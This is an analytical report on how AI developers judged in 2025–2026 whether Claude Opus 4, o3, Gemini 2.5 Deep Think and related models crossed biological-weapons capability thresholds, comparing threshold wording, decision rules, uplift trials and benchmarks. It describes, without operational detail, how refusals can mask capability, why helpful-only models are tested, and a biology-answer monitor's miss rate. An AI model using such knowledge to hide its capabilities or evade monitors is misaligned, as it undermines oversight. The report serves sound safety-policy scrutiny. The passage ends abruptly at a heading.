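# How consistently AI developers judge whether similar models have crossed dangerous-capability thresholds

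## What a threshold determination is and when two models are comparable

In 2023, companies that build the most capable AI models began publishing policies on the gravest risks of their products, chiefly help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Most of these policies contain capability thresholds. Each threshold describes a dangerous ability, and the developer promises stronger safeguards for any model that has it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy, nine of which set capability thresholds. Each company tests its own models and decides for itself whether one has reached a threshold.

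Between April and August 2025, three of these companies released models of roughly similar general ability and came to three different findings about biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI released o3 in April, and its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published in June, still placed the model below the company's threshold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May with stronger protections, although it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August and reported that the model had set off an alert, but that more study was needed to know whether it had reached the threshold itself. The findings may differ because the models differ or because the companies reached them in different ways, and telling which requires examining each part of a finding separately.

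### The parts of a determination

A threshold determination is a developer's formal finding that a model has reached a capability threshold, has not reached it, or may have. It has four parts: the wording of the threshold, the tests that staff run on the model, the rule that turns the results into a decision, and the duties that follow. Two companies can reach different findings about the same model even if they differ only in how they word the threshold or how they interpret a score.

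Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines CBRN-3, which in 2025 was the company's biological threshold for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of security and deployment protections. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's equivalent is High capability, the lower of the two levels in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and its equivalent is CBRN Uplift Level 1. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) defines this level, and its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) repeats the definition with a footnote on the baseline. The table quotes each company's definition, divided into its elements.

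| Threshold | Who gets help | How much help | To do what | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" | "significantly help" | "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons" | "2023-level online resources" |
| OpenAI, High biological and chemical capability | "'novice' actors (anyone with a basic relevant technical background)" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "create known biological or chemical threats" | "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021" |
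| Google DeepMind, CBRN Uplift Level 1 | "a low-resourced actor" | "significantly assist", with "dual-use scientific protocols" | "a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event" | "a counterfactual of not using generative AI systems" |

These texts are from summer 2025, and two are now out of date. METR recorded that by December 2025 Google DeepMind had reworded its level to cover "low to medium resourced actors". The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists versions up to 3.4, dated July 2026.

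The three definitions broadly describe someone without a weapons background getting enough help from a model to cause severe harm, but they differ on who that person is. Anthropic and OpenAI describe the person by education, while Google DeepMind does so by resources. A rich amateur fits Anthropic's description, since the company assumes in an appendix that attackers have funding and up to a year to work. The same amateur may not count under Google DeepMind's wording, but a trained microbiologist with no money does.

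The thresholds also differ in what the person must achieve. OpenAI's covers only the creation of a known threat. Anthropic's main text requires help both to make or obtain a weapon and to deploy it, but the appendix to the same policy lists "obtaining, producing, or deploying", so a model that helped with only one of those steps would meet the appendix's version of the threshold but not the main text's. Google DeepMind starts from an outcome, mass casualties, and works back to the ability needed to cause it. OpenAI also left nuclear and radiological weapons out of its threshold, partly because, it argued, nobody can study them fully outside a classified setting.

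Thresholds also differ in their baseline, which is what the model has to improve on. An older baseline makes a threshold easier to reach, because everything that has become possible since then counts toward the model's improvement. Based on this alone, OpenAI's threshold, with its 2021 baseline, should if anything be the easiest of the three to reach. But OpenAI was the company that judged its model to be below the threshold, so the baseline can't explain the split. Anthropic's 2023 baseline is harder to interpret, because chatbots were already online that year. Anthropic probably meant to exclude them. In the announcement about Claude Opus 4, it described its new protections as aimed at help beyond what people can do without large language models.

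None of the three companies puts a number on "significantly", "meaningful" or "substantial". Anthropic concedes in footnotes that the comparison with 2023 is hard to make in practice and that it is unsure how to choose a specific threshold. It keeps a list of the capabilities that would worry it but treats the list as sensitive. OpenAI wrote in June 2025 that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about the routes to a biological weapon. Outsiders therefore cannot apply any of the three thresholds from its wording alone.

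What a threshold means therefore depends mostly on the tests. OpenAI uses two kinds. It runs automated "scalable evaluations" on every covered model, each with an indicative threshold, which is a score fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability. Its "deep dives" are slower and more expensive, and can include probing by human experts or studies in a real laboratory. Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations", which have their own alert threshold. Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance in October 2024, arguing that predefined tests may miss new risks or may trigger well short of the level that matters. Under its 2025 policy, staff had to build an argument from the likely threat scenarios, test results, a serious attempt to draw out the model's full ability, and a forecast of how far results would improve before the next round.

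No company can test directly whether a model has crossed the threshold, since that would mean watching a novice make a weapon. Companies use proxies instead, and the quick ones can only provide evidence that a model is below the threshold. Google DeepMind explains that the knowledge covered by its multiple-choice questions is necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm. A model that fails them is probably safe on this count, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous, and the company has to rely on expert judgement. As models improve, the quick tests therefore stop being useful for ruling out danger before there is any evidence that the models have crossed the threshold.

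The last part, the duties, is mostly to protect the model's parameters from theft and to block or monitor dangerous use. The duties also differ between companies, and a company with heavier duties has more reason to care how a borderline case is decided.

### Ruling in, ruling out and taking precautions

A company rules out a threshold by showing with enough confidence that a model is below it, and rules it in by showing that the model is at or above it. Because tests are imperfect, the evidence sometimes supports neither claim, and what the company does then depends on where its policy puts the burden of proof.

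In a hypothetical example, three companies use the same 100-question test. They agree that a model at the threshold would score 70 and that the test has a margin of error of 10 points either way. A new model scores 62, so its true score lies between 52 and 72.

- The rule-out company keeps its ordinary safeguards only if the whole range lies under 70. The top of the range is 72, so the company applies the stronger safeguards. It has not found that the model reached the threshold. This is a precautionary designation.
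- The rule-in company adds safeguards only if the whole range lies at 70 or above. The bottom of the range is 52, so it declares the model below the threshold and releases it as usual.
- The alert company has drawn a line at 60, ten points under the threshold, to catch models that might cross before the next round of tests. It announces an alert, orders more study and leaves the finding open.

All three developers would have left their safeguards unchanged at any score below 60 and acted at any score of 80 or above, so they disagree only about scores from 60 to 79. None of them misread the test or cheated.

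The size of that range depends on how precise the test is. If the margin of error shrinks to 3 points, the rule-out company can clear a model that scores 62, because the top of that model's range is now 65. If the margin doubles to 20, the rule-out company must protect every model that scores 50 or more, while the rule-in company does nothing until a model scores 90. An imprecise test therefore makes a rule-out company protect more models and lets a rule-in company put off protecting them, which is the main reason to care about which rule a developer has.

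Real policies are messier than this but similar. Anthropic's policy is closest to the rule-out company's. If Anthropic's staff could not make the required case that a model was far enough below the threshold, the company would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It foresaw "a substantial period" when it could not rule the risk out even though models were not demonstrably close to the threshold. The chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision.

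Google DeepMind's policy resembles the alert company's. Its alert threshold flags that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next evaluations, so a model can trigger an alert while still below that level. Google DeepMind then assesses the model and prepares a response plan, which may consist only of more testing if the model is far from the level. For Deep Think, it also added protections because it could not "rule out" that the model had reached the level, so that release involved a precautionary designation as well as an alert.

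OpenAI's framework is the hardest to classify. A committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and may find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. If the automated test results stay under their indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model is below High. If the results go over, the framework sets no fixed consequence, because the finding also, in OpenAI's words, "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's advice. The framework has no default like Anthropic's for uncertain cases. It doesn't require proof of danger before the company acts, and OpenAI committed to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross the threshold. But it allows a finding that a model is below the threshold on evidence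 that would have required Anthropic to upgrade its protections.

### When two models are comparable

Different findings are a sign of inconsistency only if the models were alike. Companies have rules for comparing their own successive models. Anthropic, for example, counted a model as "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested if it performed as though it had at least four times the effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better algorithms), or if six months' worth of improvements in technique had accumulated. Comparing models from different companies requires outside measurements. Here, two models are comparable if their results on the same measurement, run in the same way, differ by no more than the measurement's error. They can be comparable in general ability, in biology, or in both. Most of the public evidence concerns general ability, although the thresholds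 concern biology.

METR's time horizon is one such general measure. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. The tasks come from software engineering and research. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives o3 a horizon of 121 minutes and Claude Opus 4 one of 101. The intervals around these figures, 74 to 201 minutes and 58 to 170, overlap for most of their length, but this is only weak evidence that the models are equal. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks alone often creates uncertainty of a factor of two in both directions. Both models faced the same tasks, however, so they share some of that error, and o3 also came out ahead on METR's older set of tasks. Most likely, o3 has a small lead.

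METR did not run xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, on the newer tasks. On the older ones, Grok 4 reached 109 minutes, compared with 94 for o3 and 86 for Opus 4. The January 2026 table has no figure for any Gemini 2.5 model. A forum post in *tdko's Shortform* relays a METR result of 39 minutes for the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, less than half the figure for o3 or Opus 4.

*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes a broader index that combines nearly 40 benchmarks. Its statistical model rates models higher for doing well on hard tests, and rates tests as harder when capable models do badly on them. Two models can therefore get comparable scores without having taken the same tests. In a 2026 edition of the index, o3 and Grok 4 both score 147.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro 146.2 and Claude Opus 4 143.1, again with overlapping intervals. Epoch AI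 found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the four-point gap between o3 and Opus 4 equals between three and four months of progress at the frontier.

Deep Think appears in neither of these sources, but the benchmark table in Google DeepMind's model card compares it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4, all without tools such as web search. The table leaves out Claude. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many academic fields, Deep Think scored 34.8% and o3 scored 20.3%. The gap was wider on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, at 60.7% against 16.7%, even though Deep Think's score came from single attempts and the rivals' scores were the best of 32. The table deserves some suspicion because Google DeepMind is reporting on its own product, but the company took most of the rivals' scores from public leaderboards,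 and the gaps are large.

| Model, with month of release in 2025 | METR horizon, newer tasks | METR horizon, older tasks | Epoch AI index | Humanity's Last Exam, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April | 121 min (74–201) | 94 min (48–165) | 147.1 (144.4–153.0) | 20.3% |
| Claude Opus 4, May | 101 min (58–170) | 86 min (44–144) | 143.1 (140.4–148.8) | no figure |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June version | no figure | 39 min, via tdko | 146.2 (143.4–152.0) | 21.6% |
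| Grok 4, July | no figure | 109 min (48–235) | 147.1 (144.7–153.7) | 25.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August | no figure | no figure | no figure | 34.8% |

o3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 are a fair match in general ability. Deep Think looks stronger, and Google DeepMind ran the full set of evaluations on it because of what it called "exceptional differences" from Gemini 2.5 Pro. An alert for Deep Think and a finding of "below" for o3 could therefore both be correct under a single rule. The determinations for o3 and Opus 4 are harder to reconcile, because Anthropic applied protections to Opus 4, which has the lowest index score in the table, while OpenAI placed o3, which shares the highest score, below the threshold.

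### From general scores to biology

There is reason to doubt that general scores track biological ability closely enough to make that damning. Two general measures can even rank the same models differently. By METR's measure, Claude Opus 4 handles tasks about twice as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro does, but Gemini 2.5 Pro is three points ahead on Epoch's index. If switching from long software tasks to a broad mix of benchmarks can reverse the order of two models, switching to laboratory biology could too. Models also differ in what their developers added to and removed from the training data, and in how much later training went into science rather than code, and a single score averages over these differences.

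Tests of biology itself are closer to what the thresholds describe. Several developers published results on the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity group SecureBio designed to measure practical laboratory troubleshooting, but they used different versions. Google DeepMind, for instance, used an earlier, multiple-choice version.

Even when the questions are identical, a model's score depends on how testers get it to answer. Refusals are the simplest case. Developers train their released models to decline dangerous requests, and a refused question usually counts as a wrong answer. If a model could answer 60 of 100 questions correctly but refuses a quarter of all questions, spread evenly, the released version scores 45. In the invented example above, that is enough to turn an alert into a clean finding, though anyone who gets past the refusals can still use the model's knowledge.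 Testers avoid this problem by using a helpful-only model, a version trained not to refuse. Anthropic committed to testing models without the safety training that could hide an ability, on the assumption that attackers may steal a model or trick it into answering. OpenAI committed to testing a version with a "negligible rate" of refusals, run at the highest settings. Google DeepMind states in the Deep Think card that it ran its capability tests without the protections it later put in place, which is a looser description. It also reports there that the released Deep Think sometimes refused harmless requests.

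A model's results also depend on its scaffold, the software that determines what instructions it gets, which tools it can use and how it may try again after an error. When METR switched scaffolds, o3's horizon on the same older tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78, which METR took as evidence that o3 was somewhat sensitive to scaffolding and prompts. On the newer tasks the two scaffolds gave nearly the same result, 116 and 119 minutes, so the effect varies even for one model. Google DeepMind tested a preliminary version of Deep Think with a slightly different prompt from the one users got. It judged that the difference did not matter for its assessment, which may well be right, but outsiders cannot check this.

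OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better prompts and scaffolds after release. Anthropic tried to account for this by requiring its staff to show that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold even with improvements that a moderately resourced group could make in the months after testing. The company admitted that it found the effects of such improvements very difficult to estimate.

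## Claude Opus 4: ASL-3 protections in May 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4. It applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 and kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2, the baseline level of all its earlier models. *System Card* (2025), Anthropic's report on how it tested the two models, states that the company found Sonnet 4 to be below the CBRN-3 threshold. Anthropic did not determine whether Opus 4 had crossed that threshold, but designated it ASL-3 as a precaution because it could not "clearly rule out ASL-3 risks".

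Anthropic's Frontier Red Team ran the tests and wrote a report, a second internal team criticised it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided. The testers worked on several snapshots of each model (versions saved during training), including helpful-only ones, and the report to the decision-makers used the best score any snapshot reached. This overstates the ability of any single version, which is safer than understating it. The threshold covers four kinds of weapon, but almost all the published evidence is about biology. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own, and the US nuclear security agency that tested for nuclear and radiological risks shared only high-level results with the company.

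Anthropic decided to apply ASL-3 protections before it had finished evaluating Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that after launching its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company resolved to protect its next most advanced model even if it had not found this necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready before they were required and to practise running them. The evaluation of Opus 4 was still under way at release, and the company might return to ASL-2 if it found that the model didn't need ASL-3. The use of ASL-3 is therefore weak evidence about what Opus 4 could do. The test results are more useful because they show why Anthropic didn't conclude that ASL-2 was enough.

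It is also debatable how voluntary the precaution was. In its announcement, Anthropic presented it as something the policy allowed, but acknowledged that the policy's default for uncertain cases was the higher level. The only alternative was therefore to delay the release until Anthropic could show that the model didn't need that level.

### The planning trial

The test closest to the wording of the threshold was a controlled trial with novices. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had access to Claude without its safeguards, and could use its extended thinking mode and research tools. Participants could use any software but got no hints about how to use it. Two outside firms, SepalAI and Mercor, supplied the participants, and the consultancy Deloitte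 graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, and the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%. Every participant made critical errors. Anthropic divided each assisted score by the control score to get the uplift, which was 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. Sonnet 3.7, tested in an earlier round of the trial, had an uplift of 1.53 times under Deloitte's updated rubric.

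Anthropic used two bounds to interpret these numbers. Uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk at acceptable levels, and uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 fell below the lower bound, but Anthropic judged the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

This was a reasonable way to interpret such a small trial. The Opus 4 group would have reached the lower bound if it had scored 70% instead of 63%, or if the control group had scored 22.5% instead of 25%. Both differences are smaller than the 13-point margin Anthropic gave for each average.

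How much that margin matters depends on what it measures, which Anthropic did not define in its account of the trial. Suppose it is the spread between individual participants, with nine people in each group:

- The average of each of these two groups is then uncertain by about 4 points, and the uplift for Opus 4 by about 0.5. The lower bound of 2.8 is well within reach of 2.53.
- The uplift for Sonnet 4 is uncertain by about 0.3, so 2.8 lies more than three standard errors above its 1.70.

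On this reading, the trial supports both of Anthropic's decisions, and Opus 4 is a real example of the rule-out company's problem, because its score is below the threshold but its range extends above it. If the margin is instead the uncertainty of the averages, all these ranges are about three times as wide, and the trial can't safely rule out that Sonnet 4 has crossed the threshold either.

The trial may also have made Opus 4 look more dangerous than it was. Writing a plan requires no laboratory skill, no materials and little persistence, and Anthropic called such trials "substantially weaker proxies" for carrying out an attack. A plan that is two and a half times better does not make a successful attack two and a half times as likely. Anthropic kept similar bounds anyway, to be conservative.

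### The rest of the biological evidence

The other tests disagreed with each other. The table sets the main results against the bars that Anthropic had chosen.

| Test | Anthropic's bar | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | 2.8× or less acceptable, 5× or more significant added risk | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Long-form virology, task 1 | under 50% rules out, over 80% rules in | 55% | 83% |
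| Long-form virology, task 2 | same | 63.5% | 72% |
| Weapons knowledge questions | better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | expert average of 22.1% | above | above |
| LAB-Bench, four parts | human level on all four | near human level on three | human level or better on three |
| Expert red-teaming | no fixed bar | some improvement | substantially more risk in some areas |

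The long-form virology tasks gave the most reason to worry. In these tasks, the model works as an agent with tools to complete a long sequence of steps related to obtaining a pathogen. Anthropic developed them with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science. A score under 50% rules the capability out, a score over 80% counts toward ruling it in, and a score in between calls for more evaluation. Opus 4 scored over 80% on the first task and between 50% and 80% on the second. Both results allow up to five attempts, so they show what the model can do with retries rather than how reliable it is. The improvement over Sonnet 3.7 came mainly from the design part of the tasks rather than the laboratory protocols.

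In red-teaming, Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience spent three days questioning the models, including helpful-only versions. They too found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process, although it still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several of Anthropic's outside testers reported that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tried before, a comparison that can't be quantified.

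The most reassuring result came from 33 questions that Deloitte staff wrote to test knowledge of biological weapons. Outside experts graded the answers by hand against those of human novices, graduates in the field and people with relevant doctorates. Opus 4 beat the people with doctorates on 17 questions, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and far below the threshold of 27. Anthropic put little trust in this result because hand grading made the scores unreliable. No model completed a separate test of evading the checks that gene-synthesis companies run on their orders. Opus 4 also did much worse than people at interpreting scientific figures, one of the four parts of LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of biology research skills.

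The Virology Capabilities Test was little help in deciding whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's bar was the average score of expert virologists. Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten it, but Anthropic had cleared that model on other evidence, and it now called the test "saturated". Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review published by Epoch AI, think this was probably a mistake, because the best score then on record, by OpenAI's o3, was 43.8%, which left plenty of room for higher scores. They and Anthropic use "saturated" differently. The test could no longer show that a model was below expert level, but it could still show which of two models was better at virology.

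The evidence justified Anthropic's decision not to rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. The worrying results came from trials with human users, questioning by experts and long tasks with tools, which resemble the threat more closely than short questions do. The reassuring results came mostly from short questions, and Anthropic doubted the grading of the most relevant set. But the evidence does not show that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so a company that required proof of danger could have looked at the same results and kept its existing safeguards.

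Anthropic also had to rule out the next level, ASL-4, which in biology concerned help for state weapons programmes. This was an easier judgement. Opus 4 scored 0.45 on a set of creative biology questions, against 0.41 for Sonnet 3.7, a difference within the margin of error. It scored clearly below the rule-out threshold on four of six computational biology tasks. An expert who spent two days with the model found it about as capable as a helpful-only version of Sonnet 3.7.

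### Sonnet 4 as a comparison

The comparison between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 is the closest this subject has to a controlled one. Anthropic assessed both models under the same policy and with the same tests, and announced the results in the same document. If it applied the policy consistently, the different outcomes should come from differences between the models.

The results mostly support treating Sonnet 4 differently from Opus 4. Sonnet 4's uplift of 1.70 times in the trial was only slightly higher than that of Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had already cleared. Deloitte's red-teamers also found Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4. The trial, the red-teaming and the long virology tasks again separated the two new models. A company that relied on quick question sets would have had trouble telling them apart, since they tied on the weapons questions and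 both beat the virologists.

The virology tasks are harder to reconcile with the decision. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, both too high to rule the capability out under Anthropic's own scheme. Anthropic responded that Sonnet 4 "remains below our rule-in threshold", which is true but irrelevant, because its policy required it to rule the threshold out. Opus 4 was also below the rule-in threshold on the second task, and Anthropic did not treat that as grounds for clearing it. In its report on the new protections, Anthropic went further and wrote that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach" the levels of concern.

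Anthropic's finding on Sonnet 4 was probably right, but it had less support than the company's wording suggests. The best defence of it is that a middling score called for more evaluation, which the trial and the red-teaming supplied. But the trial tested an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released model. The company planned more analysis and did not expect it to change the outcome. The case also shows how much freedom staff have even when the policy and the tests stay fixed. Anthropic treated a passing result for Opus 4 as too close to call, yet found that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold despite two inconclusive results.

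### Epoch AI's criticism of the trial

Outsiders can check very little of this. Three weeks after the release, Ho and Berg reviewed the biological testing of eight AI companies and cited Anthropic's trial as an example of a result that readers can't interpret. Anthropic did not explain where the bounds of 2.8 and 5 came from. It also kept the grading rubric secret, so outsiders don't know what a plan had to contain to score 25% or 63%.

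If a plan can't score more than 100%, no model could have reached the upper bound, the level that Anthropic associated with significant added risk. The control group scored 25%, so the largest possible uplift was 4 times, and an uplift of 5 times would have required a score of 125%. Anthropic offered an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining it. Ho and Berg guess that it means the share of the assisted score that the model contributed, which for Opus 4 is 38 points out of 63, or 0.60. But an uplift of 5 times always gives a share of exactly 0.8, so this would be the same bound. Ho and Berg would find it more natural to subtract one score from the other, in which case the assisted group would have needed 105%. On either definition, a trial with this control group and a maximum score of 100% could rule out significant added risk or leave the question open, but could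 not establish that a model posed such a risk.

Ho and Berg accept that some of the secrecy is justified, since a detailed rubric might help an attacker. But Anthropic also left out the range of possible scores, which would not help anyone build a weapon. They also point out that companies have an incentive to test too little or underreport what they find, because a worrying result creates extra work, and they suggest giving more weight to tests by outside bodies. The hidden rubric matters more for Anthropic's decision on Sonnet 4 than for its decision on Opus 4, because only the Opus 4 decision went against that incentive.

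Ho and Berg could be this specific because Anthropic had published more than its rivals. They counted ten biological evaluations for Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and found no clear thresholds for individual tests in the reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

Their other criticism applies to the whole industry. Sceptics argue that biology depends on manual skills that people learn only by practice, and on laboratories that are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. A written trial hardly tests either obstacle. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes some evidence on manual skills. In 2024 the company ran a pilot in a real laboratory with eight people and basic procedures, and found no sign that access to Claude helped. But the participants without Claude also did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint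 that manual skill may be less of a barrier than many assume. Eight people are too few to support either conclusion, and a model has little room to help when the control group does well. Anthropic was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study to follow this up.

Ho and Berg conclude that existing tests do not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They also conclude that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. These conclusions are consistent because the tests cannot rule out the danger either.

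### Later classifications

Anthropic does not appear to have made a final finding on Opus 4. In August 2025 it released an update, Claude Opus 4.1, under the same protections, and its *System Card Addendum* (2025) again described ASL-3 as a precautionary measure. The update was not "notably more capable" than Opus 4 under the policy's definition, so the policy did not require a new full evaluation. Anthropic ran only automated tests, without the human trial or red-teaming that might have settled the question. Opus 4.1 scored slightly higher than Opus 4 on the first virology task and slightly lower on the second. In a post of 5 September, Anthropic still described the protections on the Opus 4 family as precautionary.

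Anthropic changed its wording in November, writing in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had applied ASL-3 "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities". Opus 4.5 scored 84.5% and 91.2% on the two virology tasks, both above the rule-in bar, which Opus 4 had passed only once. This was the closest Anthropic came in 2025 to finding that a model had crossed CBRN-3, but it determined only that the safeguards were "appropriate". It also stated that passing a rule-in test does not automatically determine the outcome, because the decision rests on all the evidence.

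By November, the difficult decision was about CBRN-4, the biological threshold for ASL-4. In a new trial, people with doctoral-level expertise wrote laboratory protocols for a demanding virology task. Anthropic had decided in advance that an uplift of more than 2 times, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18, would be a warning sign. Opus 4.5 gave an uplift of 1.97 times, with an average of 5.8 critical failures. (Opus 4 gave an uplift of 1.82 times in an earlier trial, in which both groups had half as much time.) Anthropic ruled out CBRN-4 although the uplift was less than 2% under the bound, whereas in May it had considered a result 10% under the bound too close to rule out ASL-3. It admitted that the case in November was "less clear" than it would have liked.

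There are reasons for treating the two results differently. Anthropic regarded the November limits as highly conservative, because a single critical failure would probably make a protocol useless, and had defined them as an important signal rather than the edge of acceptable risk. Other tests, including red-teaming by outside groups, suggested that the model did not need ASL-4. Still, the precautionary reasoning Anthropic used in May would also have supported a precautionary designation in November. One practical difference was that by May the company had spent months preparing the stronger protections. A developer may find it easier to say that it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold when it is ready to meet the resulting requirements.

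By 2026 Anthropic was using two new categories, which it explains on its Transparency Hub, a website that summarises its findings for each model (Anthropic, 2026). CB-1 covers models that would give real help to a person with only basic technical training who is trying to produce existing chemical or biological weapons. Like CBRN-3, it concerns help for novices, but it leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons. CB-2 covers help in developing new chemical or biological weapons, whereas CBRN-4 was about improving state programmes.

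The larger change is that Anthropic now conservatively treats its new models as having CB-1 capabilities, the lower level, and gives them matching safeguards, rather than trying to establish whether each one has crossed the line. In its summary for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, it wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes" the threshold for basic weapons. "Any model" includes Opus 4, which, fourteen months earlier, Anthropic had said it was still evaluating. The company applies the same policy even to Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October 2026 on which it ran only automated biology tests. A model like Sonnet 4, with middling scores and an incomplete trial, would now probably get the protections by default.

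The contested findings are now about CB-2, which Anthropic still rules out one model at a time. It found that Claude Opus 5.5, its leading general model in September 2026, was below the threshold, mainly because expert red-teamers saw it struggle to produce new ideas, misrepresent scientific papers and make errors that a non-specialist would miss. This judgement about scientific originality is even harder for outsiders to check than an uplift score. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 broader biology safeguards than it gave the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5, although it had found both models to be below CB-2.

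## OpenAI's o3, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5: from below High to High

Between April and August 2025, OpenAI went from placing its best reasoning models below High capability in biology to treating them as High, but described their ability in almost the same words. In April, it judged o3 and the smaller o4-mini below the threshold but "on the cusp" of it. In July, it treated ChatGPT agent, a product from the same family as o3, as High. In August, it also treated GPT-5's main reasoning model as High, although it wrote that this model "remains on the cusp".

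### o3 and o4-mini in April

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April, a day after it updated its Preparedness Framework, so they were the first models it judged under the new version. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, the Safety Advisory Group found both models below High in every area the framework tracks.

OpenAI explained its biology judgment only briefly. It wrote that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which it considered a limited risk because such people already have a lot of expertise. But the High threshold is about helping novices. On that, OpenAI wrote only that several tests indicated its models were on the cusp of giving meaningful help, and that it expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". It did not explain why the results put o3 just below the threshold rather than just above it.

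Those results came from four sets of questions, which OpenAI used again for its later models:

- **Long-form questions** cover five stages of creating a biological threat. Helpful-only versions of both models scored above 20% on every stage. OpenAI gave no human score for comparison and thought that the test was close to saturation.
- **Virology troubleshooting** consists of 350 questions from SecureBio about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The average human score was 40%.
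- **Open-ended protocol questions** describe the result of a published laboratory procedure with a serious error in it and ask how to fix it. Nineteen scientists with doctorates answered the 108 questions. Their median score was 42%, and their consensus score was 54%.
- **Tacit knowledge questions** ask about things that people normally learn from colleagues or from their own laboratory work. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and the expert consensus score was 80%.

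o3 beat the human average on virology, but so did every other model that OpenAI tested, including the older GPT-4o. On tacit knowledge, it beat the 80th-percentile expert but not the consensus. On the protocol questions, a helpful-only version with web browsing scored 43%, which is about one question better than the median expert. Every other version scored below the median.

The framework requires an indicative threshold for each automated test, but the April card compares its biology results only with human baselines. In August, OpenAI published an indicative threshold for a new troubleshooting test, set at the 80th-percentile expert's score. If it had used the same percentile for the tacit knowledge test, the threshold would have been 63%, which o3 had already exceeded in April. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group could still have found o3 below High, but it would have had to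 base that finding on its own judgement rather than on the model's scores.

None of the four tests measured uplift, meaning how much a novice would gain from the model's advice. They compared the model with experts, which shows only how good an adviser it might be. Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4, despite its faults, did compare novices with and without the model. The outside tests reported in OpenAI's April card covered autonomy, deception and cyberattacks, but not biology.

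OpenAI treated o3 as below High but still added a monitor that could block dangerous answers about biology. In a simulation, the monitor missed 4 of 309 conversations that testers had flagged as unsafe. For a model below High, OpenAI did not have to show that such safeguards were sufficient.

### The June notice

On 18 June, OpenAI announced that it expected upcoming models to reach High. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quotes Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as expecting "some of the successors of our o3" to reach that level. He was more worried about people copying threats that experts already understood than about entirely new ones.

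According to the notice, OpenAI had already put early versions of its planned safeguards on o3 and other current models, and had used the experience to improve its technical systems and "work out the kinks" in human review. Like Anthropic before Opus 4, it was preparing the stronger protections before it found that any model needed them. By the next major release, four weeks later, a precautionary designation had become much easier to make.

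### ChatGPT agent in July

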